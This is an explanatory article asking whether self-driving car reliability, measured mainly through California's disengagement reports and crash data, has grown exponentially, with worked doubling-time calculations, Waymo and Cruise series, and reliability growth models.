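# Has progress in self-driving cars been exponential, and can its doubling time be compared with those of other fields?

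## What it means for driving ability to grow exponentially

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving, using cameras, radar and other sensors to track its surroundings. Companies rushed into the field after several teams completed the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robot cars in traffic. Investors had put in about $160 billion by 2022, according to an *Automotive News* figure cited in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). By 2024, taxis with nobody in the driver's seat were carrying passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

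People have mostly tracked the progress of self-driving cars by the miles a car covers between human takeovers, crashes or deaths. Engineers use doubling times to describe progress in computer chips, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has given one for driving alongside those for software and reasoning tasks. A doubling time summarises a record well only if the growth is exponential, meaning that the measure multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time.

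### The events behind the numbers

A disengagement occurs when a human takes control back from the self-driving system or the system hands it over. Miles per disengagement is the number of miles the system drove divided by the number of disengagements in the same period. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements. Its rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered deactivations that followed a failure of the technology or were needed for safe operation. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules in 2026, described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Since the regulator's description is broader than its own rule, companies are unlikely to have all counted the same events.

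Disengagements also vary in seriousness. Brad Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains that safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so a company has to replay the scene in a simulator to find out what the car would have done alone. Sometimes nothing would have happened. In other cases the car would have blocked traffic, drifted out of an empty lane, or hit something. A disengagement counts as critical if the person reporting it judged it necessary for safety, so the number of critical disengagements depends partly on judgement.

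Crashes and deaths are less open to interpretation, though a crash still has to be defined. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires a report if an automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of a crash and the crash met certain criteria, such as an airbag deployment or an injured pedestrian.

For any of these events, one can state a rate per mile or its inverse, the mean distance between failures. Two crashes per million miles equals 500,000 miles per crash, and halving the rate doubles the distance. Fatality-free distance, by contrast, is the running total that a fleet has driven without a death. It grows every day the cars are driven, even if their driving doesn't improve, and estimating a death rate from it requires separate statistical methods.

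### Who is driving, and where

In supervised driving, the system drives while a human at the wheel watches and intervenes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry standard, divides automation into six levels (0 to 5). At Level 2, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take control; from Level 3 up, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. Driving a prototype of a higher-level system with a safety driver aboard still counts as supervised driving. Driverless miles are driven with no human at the wheel, though remote staff may assist, as Waymo's do in unusual situations.

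When a safety driver supervises a self-driving car, its crash rate depends on the driver as well as the software. Safety drivers prevent some crashes that the software would have caused, but only if they are paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman near Phoenix while, investigators were told, its safety driver watched a television show. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, studied 168 crashes of test cars in California and found a disengagement in 24% of the crash sequences. They warned that the resulting crash rates do not reflect the true safety of the driving systems, because human operators kept intervening.

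The operating area, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is allowed to drive. Examples in *Driving Automation Definitions* include a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Suppose a system that never improves fails once per 1,000 miles in cities and once per 10,000 on highways. With a tenth of its miles on highways, it covers about 1,100 miles per failure. With nine tenths on highways, it covers about 5,300, nearly five times as many, using the same software.

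### The doubling time

If a measure M doubles every T years, then over a period Δt it grows by the factor 2^(Δt/T). Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for T gives

T = Δt × ln 2 / ln(M2/M1)

where M1 and M2 are the values at the start and end of the period. Suppose a test fleet records 1,000 miles per disengagement in its first year, then 1,700, 4,400, 7,000 and finally 16,000. From first to last the measure grew 16-fold in four years, so T = 4 × 0.693 / 2.773, or one year. The yearly growth factors, each value divided by the one before it, are 1.7, 2.6, 1.6 and 2.3. Leave out the last year and the doubling time becomes 12.8 months; leave out the first instead and it is 11.1. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all five values makes the answer depend less on the two end points, and here it gives almost exactly 12 months.

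The doubling-time formula gives a number for any two different positive values, whether or not the change between them was exponential. Human driving in the US is an example. The death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). By the formula, the distance driven per death doubled every 33 years. But the rate was already 1.08 in 2014, so extrapolating the long-term trend from that year would have predicted a further fall over the next decade, when the rate actually rose.

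### Four shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a measure by the same factor each year, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications. Linear growth adds the same number of miles each year, so its yearly growth factor falls towards 1 and its curve flattens on that scale. Power-law growth, in which the measure rises as a fixed power of elapsed time, such as its square or cube, also flattens, but more gently. It becomes a straight line only if the time axis is logarithmic too, which requires knowing the date from which to measure elapsed time. S-shaped growth is almost exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling, so its growth factor starts out nearly constant and later drops to 1.

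The invented records in the table all start at 1,000 miles per failure and reach 8,000 five years later. The power law is 8 times the cube of the programme's age in years, and the record begins when the programme is five years old. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10,000 miles per failure.

| Shape | Miles per failure, years 0 to 5 | Yearly growth factors | Year 10, if the shape holds |
|---|---|---|---|
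| Exponential | 1,000; 1,520; 2,300; 3,480; 5,280; 8,000 | 1.52 every year | 64,000 |
| Power law | 1,000; 1,730; 2,740; 4,100; 5,830; 8,000 | 1.73, 1.59, 1.49, 1.42, 1.37 | 27,000 |
| Linear | 1,000; 2,400; 3,800; 5,200; 6,600; 8,000 | 2.40, 1.58, 1.37, 1.27, 1.21 | 15,000 |
| S-shaped | 1,000; 1,850; 3,180; 4,880; 6,610; 8,000 | 1.85, 1.72, 1.54, 1.35, 1.21 | 9,900 |

The end-point formula gives all four the same doubling time of 20 months, but five years later the highest projection is more than six times the lowest.

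If the data were exact, the growth factors would be enough to tell whether progress was exponential. But real yearly figures rest on counts of rare events, which vary by chance. If failures occur independently, a count of n typically varies by about √n, so the relative uncertainty is about 1/√n, or a third for nine failures. A fleet with nine failures in 90,000 miles has a measured distance of 10,000 miles per failure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5,300 to 21,900.

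Growth factors are even more uncertain, since each combines two uncertain counts. With nine failures in each of two years, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 either way. A true factor of 1.52 could easily show up as 0.95, an apparent decline, or as 2.4. The best exponential curve through the table's power-law record comes within about 10% of all six points. Every year would need around 130 failures for the record's departure from that curve to reach two standard errors. The linear record departs most from an exponential, but with nine failures a year the departure would still be only one and a half standard errors. Failures that come in clusters, such as several from one bad software release, make the noise larger.

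The problem gets worse as the cars improve. A fleet that drives 90,000 miles every year and follows the exponential row has 90 failures in year 0 and 11 in year 5, so the latest points, which matter most to a forecast, are the least certain. Counts this small are common in published studies. Song and colleagues' data include nine crashes in 2015 and twelve in 2016, and they report that early comparisons with human drivers, each based on fewer than 20 crashes, gave conflicting results about which was safer.

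### How far people drive between crashes

Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles in 2024. Police reported an estimated 6.18 million crashes, and 39,254 people died, according to NHTSA. This works out to one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles and one death per 84 million. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives the newest official rate, 1.02 for January to June, or about one death per 98 million miles. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second, so the full-year figure for 2025 is a more reliable reference. The common rule of thumb of one death per 80 million miles slightly overstates the current death rate but is close to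 the average of the past decade.

These levels are averages for the whole country and all kinds of road. Templeton's older round numbers are one death per 80 million miles for all driving and one per 180 million on highways, so a system that drives only on highways must average more than twice as many miles per death to match human drivers there. Rates also vary by state. NHTSA's 2025 estimates are 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts, 1.11 in California and 1.50 in Arizona.

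The crash figure is less certain than the death figure. It comes from a national sample that NHTSA describes in *Traffic Safety Facts*, and it excludes crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, includes unreported crashes and puts the 2024 total at 13.1 million, or one per 250,000 miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and the 6.18 million police-reported crashes involved 10.9 million vehicles. The average vehicle therefore drove about 300,000 miles for each police-reported crash it was involved in. This is the figure to compare with a company's fleet if the company counts every crash involving one of its cars.

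### Why a curve can rise

A curve of self-driving progress can rise because the system improves, because it is used more, or because people count its failures differently. Only the first is growth in driving ability. To isolate that growth, one needs a failure rate that falls while the operating area, the supervision and the definition of a failure stay the same.

Any total depends on how much the cars are driven. In Song and colleagues' data, crashes rose from nine in 2015 to 73 in 2019, doubling every 16 months. But 2019 accounted for 43% of both the crashes and the test miles over the five years, so its crash rate equalled the average for the whole period. The doubling time measures how quickly crashes accumulated as testing expanded, not how quickly safety declined. Fatality-free distance also depends on use, but in that case more driving makes the fleet look better.

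Changes in how companies count also affect rates. A company that stops reporting four out of five takeovers multiplies its miles per disengagement by five, which is 2.3 doublings, even if its cars drive no better. According to Templeton, Apple reported every disengagement in the first half of one year, including ordinary software warnings, and only the significant ones in the second half.

Regulators also change definitions. California's new rules, dated 28 April 2026 in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), ended disengagement reporting. The California DMV had concluded that this reporting offered no meaningful safety insight, and it now asks about takeovers after a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. At the federal level, an NHTSA amendment that took effect in June 2025 added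 a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA also changed the data field its charts use to identify such crashes, from one recording how the vehicle was equipped to one recording which system was engaged. A crash curve that spans June 2025 therefore combines counts made in two different ways.

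## California's disengagement reports since 2015

California's disengagement reports are the natural place to look for a doubling time because they give the distance driven and the failures for the same companies each year.

### What companies had to report

Every holder of a testing permit, with or without safety drivers in its cars, had to file a report by 1 January for the twelve months from December to November. (Below, "2020" means the year to November 2020.) In a driverless car, a disengagement was a deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. For each disengagement, the California Code of Regulations required the type of road, the party that initiated it, whether a driver was aboard, and a description of the cause in plain language. Companies also had to report the miles each car drove each month. In February 2021 the state suspended the licence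 of Kaizr, which had tested on public roads without filing a report, according to The Robot Report.

The reports left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, and any system below Level 3. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows operation beyond the testing stage, so even millions of miles driven in California could be missing from the record.

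It was also unclear whether manufacturers had to report routine takeovers. When the DMV adopted its definition, it explained that it did not want manufacturers "reporting each common or routine disengagement". Waymo quoted this remark in its 2016 filing, and WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* reproduced it. In 2026, the department described the rule more broadly, contradicting its earlier explanation.

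### Waymo and Cruise, year by year

Only Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, have a series long enough to be worth fitting a curve to. The first reports covered September 2014 to November 2015, so the table starts with 2016, the first twelve-month period.

| Year | Waymo test miles | Waymo disengagements | Waymo miles per disengagement | Factor on the year before | Cruise miles per disengagement |
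|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | at least 574,000 | at least 112 | 5,128 | – | 54 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,596 | 1.09 | – |
| 2018 | 1.26 million | about 114 | 11,017 | 1.97 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | – | – | 13,200 | 1.20 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 | 2.27 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | 8,000 | 0.27 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | below 19,234 | – | – |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,234 | – | – |

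Waymo's rates for 2016 and 2017 come from The Robot Report, and the 2018 rate comes from Waymo (2019). The 2018 mileage is from Automotive Fleet, and the 2020 mileage is from Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*. The lower bound for 2016 is based on Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*, which reports 112 disengagements on ordinary streets and none on freeways. The 2021 count is from dot.LA.

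The 2025 figures are the DMV's, as copied in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The press release also says that Waymo's rate improved from 2024 to 2025, so the 2025 rate is an upper limit for 2024. The table omits 2022 and 2023 because the only published figures for those years, discussed below, conflict with the state's own totals.

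Cruise's 2016 figure of about 54 miles per disengagement comes from a rate of 18.51 disengagements per 1,000 miles, over only about 10,000 miles of driving. For 2019, an article reproduced on the site thevergetoday gives 68 disengagements in 831,040 miles, or about 12,200 miles per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Cruise's miles per disengagement rose 134% that year, which implies a 2018 figure of about 5,200.

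Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary, doesn't have a usable series. It drove about 155,000 test miles in 2021 and 1.2 million in 2025, when it recorded 20 disengagements, or one per 60,682 miles. With so few events, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

### Doubling times from the same record

The end-point formula gives these doubling times.

| Company and window | Growth over the window | Doubling time |
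|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2016 to 2017 | 1.09-fold | 95 months |
| Waymo, 2017 to 2018 | 1.97-fold | 12 months |
| Waymo, 2016 to 2019 | 2.6-fold | 26 months |
| Waymo, 2017 to 2020 | 5.4-fold | 15 months |
| Waymo, 2016 to 2020 | 5.8-fold | 19 months |
| Waymo, 2021 to 2025 | 2.4-fold | 38 months |
| Waymo, 2016 to 2025 | 3.8-fold | 57 months |
| Cruise, 2016 to 2020 | 528-fold | 5 months |
| Cruise, 2018 to 2020 | 5.5-fold | 10 months |

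Waymo's doubling time falls from 26 months to 15 when a three-year window is moved forward by one year, from 2016–2019 to 2017–2020. In early 2021, someone arguing that progress was fast could have accurately quoted 15 months, and a sceptic could have accurately quoted 26.

Still, an exponential curve fits Waymo's first five years fairly well. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of its miles per disengagement gives a doubling time of 19 months, and every point is within about 20% of the fitted value. Much of the remaining scatter could be chance. Waymo's 2020 rate is based on only 21 disengagements, so its 95% interval runs from about 19,600 to 48,400 miles per disengagement. In November 2017, Waymo's cars drove 30,517 miles with one disengagement, a better rate than in 2020 as a whole, but a single month is too little data to show that Waymo had reached its 2020 level three years early.

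Cruise's miles per disengagement started very low in 2016 and grew nearly tenfold a year until 2018. Growth then slowed to 2.34-fold in 2019 and 2.33-fold in 2020. The record looks more regular without 2016, but two nearly equal growth factors in a row are weak evidence of a law. The annual averages also hide considerable variation within each year. Cruise had 43 of its 68 disengagements in 2019 in the first six months, and it reported more than 60,000 miles per disengagement for the second half of 2020, twice the average for that year.

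### The break in 2021

In 2021 Waymo recorded 292 disengagements, up from 21 in 2020. It also drove nearly four times as far, which accounts for part of the rise, but the distance per disengagement still fell by almost three quarters. Chance can't explain the drop, because the 95% interval for 2021, about 7,100 to 9,000 miles per disengagement, is far below the bottom of the 2020 interval. Waymo attributed the increase in disengagements to the introduction of a new vehicle, according to an article reproduced on the site techyes.

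If that explanation is right, the 2020 and 2021 figures describe different vehicles. A new vehicle can have new sensors in new positions, so software that worked well on the old one has to be tested again. The company might have made its best progress in the year it published its worst rate. Outsiders can't check this, because the published summaries of the rate don't separate the old vehicle's miles from the new one's.

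Adding 2021 to the fit for 2016 to 2020 lengthens the doubling time from 19 months to 39, and adding 2025 as well lengthens it to five years. Extending the 2016 to 2020 trend to 2025 gives about 225,000 miles per disengagement, nearly twelve times what Waymo reported that year. Waymo's miles per disengagement in 2025 were still a third below their 2020 level.

Waymo's full series has a break in it, so it is neither exponential nor flattening. Its growth factors were 1.09, 1.97, 1.20, 2.27 and then 0.27, whereas flattening would have brought them steadily down towards 1. A slower recovery followed, averaging about 25% a year to 2025, but it has only two firm data points, too few to show its shape.

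### A claim that progress is "logarithmic"

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compiles California figures for 2020 to 2023 and describes improvement factors of 1.45 to 2.79 as "logarithmic, not exponential", because each further gain gets harder as a system matures.

The size of a growth factor doesn't show whether growth is exponential or logarithmic. A measure that multiplies by the same factor every year is growing exponentially, whether that factor is 1.45 or 2.79. In logarithmic growth, the measure rises in proportion to the logarithm of elapsed time, so its yearly factors shrink. For example, a logarithmic curve that rises from 30,000 to 60,000 miles per disengagement in three years would reach about 45,000 after the first year and 53,800 after the second, giving yearly factors of about 1.50, 1.20 and 1.12.

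Chen and colleagues' own Waymo figures start and end in almost the same places: 29,945, 36,908, 48,712 and 59,996. The annual growth factors, 1.23, 1.32 and 1.23, don't fall steadily, so on these numbers Waymo's progress was close to exponential, with a doubling time of three years. The paper puts the growth at about 19% a year because it spreads the doubling over four years, but four annual values span only three years of growth, so the right figure is 26%. The factors for the Chinese-American company Pony.ai, 1.34, 2.36 and 1.57, show no steady trend. Only Cruise's factors fall each year, from 1.34 to 1.12 to 0.90, and the last is a decline, which a logarithmic curve cannot produce. None of the nine factors equals 1.45 or 2.79.

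Chen and colleagues' data also conflict with other records. They give Waymo 63 disengagements in 2021, while other accounts of the state's release give 292. Their three companies together drove 9.83 million miles in 2023, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) puts the total for all companies at 9,068,861. That was about 3.3 million more than in 2022, so the 2022 total was roughly 5.8 million, which the paper's three companies also exceed. The paper gives Waymo 7.14 million miles in 2023, the same figure it quotes elsewhere for a study of crashes in Waymo's driverless service, so it may have confused the two. Either way, the recorded drop in 2021 contradicts the paper's smooth climb from 2020 to 2023.

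The claim has a sensible basis, since each doubling may well take more testing and engineering than the one before, as rare situations make up more of what is left to fix. But progress can still be exponential over calendar time if a company raises its spending and mileage fast enough. Models of reliability growth relate failures to the amount of testing, which distinguishes the difficulty of each doubling from the time it takes.

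### Different companies, different counts

Even an unbroken curve would be hard to interpret, partly because companies describe and classify disengagements in their own ways. Ward analysed the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports and found only 312 distinct descriptions, because each company used its own stock wording. When he sorted the texts with a clustering algorithm, more than half fell into one broad group, in which the car had departed from expected safe behaviour. Waymo's 2017 filing used labels such as "unwanted maneuver" (19 cases) and "perception discrepancy" (16 cases), and a car that swerves because it misjudged an object could plausibly fit either label.

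Companies probably applied different thresholds for what to report, given how widely their figures varied, though their different wording doesn't prove it. In 2016 Waymo's reported distance between disengagements was about 95 times Cruise's. According to a leaked Uber document from March 2017, that company's cars drove less than one mile between takeovers. Cruise then raised its own figure almost a hundredfold in two years. Better software surely accounts for much of that increase, but a narrower view of which takeovers to report could have contributed, and the filings don't show how much each mattered. Researchers can't reclassify the events either. One team that Ward cites tried to recreate the situations as virtual test scenarios and found that many entries contained too little information.

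The descriptions are more useful for finding out what goes wrong, which doesn't require a rate that is comparable from year to year. Ward traced 1,926 of the 2023 disengagements to wrong predictions that led to a poor planned path. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) also drew on the 2022 and 2023 reports to help assess the technology's current limitations.

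### Roads and drivers

Miles per disengagement also depend on where a company tests. California's rule made it impossible to correct for this by calculating a separate rate for each type of road. Companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement, but they had to report mileage only as a monthly total per car. Waymo reported 112 disengagements on streets in 2016 and none on freeways, which could mean that its cars handled freeways perfectly or that they rarely drove on them.

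The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Ward describes a study of the reports up to November 2018 which found that the systems were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, even though city traffic is more complex. So one can't assume that a move into the city lowers a company's figure, or adjust the figure upward to compensate.

Safety drivers change too. According to Ward's review of earlier research, test drivers initiated 80% of the disengagements in reports up to 2020, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Another study, of the reports up to 2019, found that system-initiated disengagements tended to become rarer with experience, while manual ones stayed frequent. It attributed this to people still not trusting the cars.

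Drivers' trust in the software can have a large effect on the disengagement rate. Suppose that drivers initiate 80 of every 100 disengagements, and that after a year in the job they take over only half as often in the same situations. The total falls from 100 to 60, and miles per disengagement rise by two thirds even though the software is the same. That is more than Waymo's gain in 2017 or 2019. The extra trust might be justified, if drivers have learned which odd manoeuvres are harmless, or it might be complacency, but the count is the same either way.

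### The best software leaves the count

The deployment exemption removes a system from the record just as it becomes good enough for commercial use, so a company's reported miles per disengagement can fall even if none of its systems has got worse. For example, a company might drive two million test miles with a mature system, which disengages once per 40,000 miles, and one million with a new vehicle, which disengages once per 8,000. It would report 175 disengagements, or about one per 17,000 miles. If it moved the mature system to a deployment permit the next year and kept testing the new one, its reported figure would fall to 8,000 miles per disengagement.

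This doesn't explain Waymo's fall in 2021, because the company had not yet reported any driverless miles in California. But it may well have affected the later figures. By 2025 Waymo was running driverless taxis commercially, and its 3.35 million test miles covered whatever it still had reason to test. This is also a good reason not to treat Zoox's 60,682 miles per disengagement, compared with Waymo's 19,234, as a threefold lead.

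State totals indicate how much the tested fleet can change from year to year. Driverless test miles fell 83%, from 3,267,792 in 2023 to 552,895 in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise's suspension in October 2023 and the exemption for deployed cars could both have contributed. Total test mileage then doubled in 2025, to more than 9 million. A disengagement rate calculated across such a changing mix of cars is a poor measure of how any one of them performs.

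### A number that companies disown and advertise

The companies have said much of this themselves, though their enthusiasm for the measure has varied. In February 2019 Waymo announced a 50% fall in its disengagement rate and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. A year later, after a much smaller improvement, it wrote that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish it from competitors.

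Kyle Vogt, who founded Cruise, wrote in January 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements are a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. In February 2021 Cruise opened a blog post with its latest annual figure for miles per disengagement and added the better figure for the second half of that year. Waymo and Cruise had good reason to criticise the measure, and Templeton also calls disengagements a "messy statistic". But both companies were more willing to publicise their figures when they were favourable.

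Once newspapers rank companies by a figure, a company has an incentive to improve that figure without improving its cars. It could test on easier routes, tell drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene, or decide after a simulation that a takeover had not been necessary for safety. The public reports don't show that Waymo or Cruise did any of this to improve its ranking, but the totals would look much the same if they had.

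A DMV spokesman told reporters in 2020 that the reports were not for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology, and the department repeated the warning about comparisons in its 2026 release. People still use the reports to rank companies. When the robotaxi developer Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure on legal liability, cited the drop as evidence that the company's technology was unproven.

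### What replaces disengagements

The California DMV published its first draft of new rules in April 2025 and approved the final version a year later. Trucking Dive reported that a revised draft had removed the disengagement reports. The DMV said stakeholders had asked for a count of system failures instead, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers.

Under the new system, companies report events including failures that stop the system from driving reliably, driverless cars that get stuck, traffic violations and hard braking. The proposed definition of hard braking in the February 2026 release is slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A sensor can establish all of that without anyone deciding whether a takeover was necessary.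 Hard braking isn't always a mistake, since it may be the correct response to a child who runs into the road.

California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) also improves on the old free-text descriptions by listing nine numbered causes, from software and hardware to weather and loss of communication. Companies must now report system failures and mileage for deployed cars as well as test cars, which fills the largest gap in the old record.

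The count of system failures also has a weakness, because it leaves out takeovers without a malfunction. If the software works as designed but misjudges what another driver is about to do, the company may decide that nothing malfunctioned. Wrong predictions caused nearly a third of the disengagements in Ward's data for 2023, and some disengagements of this kind could now go unreported.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions took effect immediately and others will follow over several months. No formula converts disengagements into system failures or hard braking, so a growth curve based on the new reports will have to start with their first year of data.

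## Models of how reliability grows with testing

A reliability growth model is a statistical model of how a system's failure rate falls as engineers test and repair it. In software testing, a failure is an event in which the system does something wrong, and a fault is the defect that causes it. Each failure reveals a fault, which engineers then repair. The remaining faults tend to cause failures less often, so each new failure takes more driving to find.

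Software engineers developed these models for ordinary programs. Merkel (2018) argued in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* that they could suit self-driving cars too. Hardware fails mainly because parts wear out, whereas most software failures come from design faults, which don't return once fixed. Merkel admits that this is only roughly true, since repairs are often imperfect and can introduce new faults.

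These models usually measure testing in miles rather than years, since calendar time matters only because it takes time to drive the miles.

### The Musa-Okumoto model

Musa and Okumoto published their model in 1984. It assumes that failures occur at random, and that the failure rate falls by the same percentage with every failure found. If μ is the number of failures so far and λ0 is the failure rate per mile at the start, then

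λ = λ0 e^(−θμ)

where θ sets how much each failure helps. With θ = 0.01, finding one failure and repairing its cause cuts the rate by about 1%.

The failure rate is also the slope of μ against τ, the miles tested so far, so dμ/dτ = λ0 e^(−θμ). Multiplying both sides by e^(θμ) and integrating from zero gives (e^(θμ) − 1)/θ = λ0τ. Solving for μ gives the usual form of the model:

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θτ)

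Differentiating this gives the failure rate after τ miles, and its inverse is the mean distance between failures:

λ(τ) = λ0/(1 + λ0θτ)

1/λ(τ) = 1/λ0 + θτ

The mean distance between failures therefore grows linearly with miles tested, while the number of failures found grows logarithmically. With θ = 0.01, every 100 miles of testing add one mile to that distance.

### Steady and doubling test mileage

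Suppose two companies start at 1,000 miles per failure, with θ = 0.01. One tests for 620,000 miles every year. The other tests for 100,000 miles in its first year, then doubles its mileage each year.

| End of year | Steady testing: total miles | Miles per failure | Doubling testing: total miles | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620,000 | 7,200 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1.24 million | 13,400 | 300,000 | 4,000 |
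| 3 | 1.86 million | 19,600 | 700,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 2.48 million | 25,800 | 1.5 million | 16,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 million | 32,000 | 3.1 million | 32,000 |
| 10 | 6.2 million | 63,000 | 102 million | 1,024,000 |

Suppose a car's reliability is proportional to the total miles its company has driven in testing, and two companies have each driven 100,000 miles. The first then drives 620,000 miles every year, while the second doubles its total every year. After five years both have driven 3.2 million miles, and their cars are equally reliable. But the reliability of the first company's cars grew 7.2-fold in the first year and only 1.24-fold in the fifth, while that of the second company's cars doubled every year. If both continue this way, after ten years the second company's cars are 16 times as reliable as the first's, although its engineers are no better at repairing faults. To keep doubling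 its total, the second company had to drive 51 million miles in the tenth year alone.

If θ stays constant, reliability can grow exponentially in calendar time only if total test mileage does. Once the distance between failures is much larger than its starting value, 1/λ0, it has the same doubling time as total test mileage. Extrapolating an exponential curve under this model therefore assumes that the company's total test mileage will keep growing exponentially.

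### The Gompertz model

The Gompertz model gives the number of failures found as

μ(τ) = a k^(b^τ)

where a is the total number of failures that testing will ever find, and b and k lie between 0 and 1. Its curve is S-shaped. Failures appear slowly while the testers are still learning where to look, then faster, and then more slowly again as few remain.

Late in testing, b^τ is close to zero and the number of failures still to come is approximately a × |ln k| × b^τ. Both this number and the failure rate shrink by the same factor with every additional mile. The mean distance between failures therefore grows exponentially with miles tested, and it could also grow exponentially over calendar time even if a company never expands its fleet. The choice between the two models greatly affects a forecast, even if both fit the past equally well.

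### Fits to the California reports

Merkel tested both models on California's disengagement reports up to 2017. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles by then and Cruise about 141,000. Because the reports didn't give the fleet's mileage at each disengagement, he used the running totals of miles and disengagements at the end of each month, and fitted the curves by least squares.

The Musa-Okumoto model fitted both companies' data better than the Gompertz model. Its standard error, roughly the typical gap between the curve and the actual running total, was 2.50 disengagements for Waymo and 2.47 for Cruise, compared with 5.70 and 7.55 for the Gompertz model. Merkel thinks the Gompertz model's S-shape is a poor match because road testers don't start out slow at finding failures. The small errors are less impressive than they look, because a running total can only rise and each month's total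 includes all the earlier ones, so almost any smooth curve of the right general shape will stay close to it.

As a harder test of the models, Merkel fitted them to the first two thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the rest. The fitting procedure found no plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The Musa-Okumoto model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, with standard errors of 2.87 and 2.77. Merkel called the results broadly consistent with the data, but the confidence intervals were wide, especially for Cruise, which drove most of its miles in the final year. Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona at the time, so its California mileage was becoming a worse measure of its total testing.

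*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) compared eight models on 51 months of Waymo data with 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, every model predicted the distance to the next one. Because the state published only monthly totals, the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the comparison to see whether the placement affected the results.

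Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities came closest to how often events occurred. Recalibration, which uses each model's past errors to correct its later predictions, brought most of the models into rough agreement on a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at random, the mean is 1.44 times the median, or about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. This agrees with the 11,017 miles per disengagement that Waymo reported for 2018.

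### Linear or exponential in calendar time?

From December 2017, the reports gave the date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used two years of these dates for Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox. It modelled the disengagement rate per mile as a function of days since the start of that period, and used mileage only to account for how much each car drove. In this version, a Musa-Okumoto curve means miles per disengagement grow linearly with calendar time, and a Gompertz curve means they eventually grow exponentially.

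The researchers compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which is lower for models that fit the data closely with few parameters. For Waymo, Gompertz scored 2,769.70 and Musa-Okumoto 2,769.78, effectively a tie, so even 224 disengagements were not enough to tell whether Waymo's progress was linear or exponential. A flexible curve with no set formula scored 2,756.21, much better than either, so Waymo's rate probably fluctuated in ways that neither model fits.

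For Cruise, the Gompertz model did better by almost four points, which is moderate evidence in its favour. The fitted rates imply that Cruise went from about 5,000 to 20,000 miles per disengagement in two years, and Waymo from about 10,000 to 20,000. Zoox didn't improve. Pony.ai appeared to improve about a hundredfold, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

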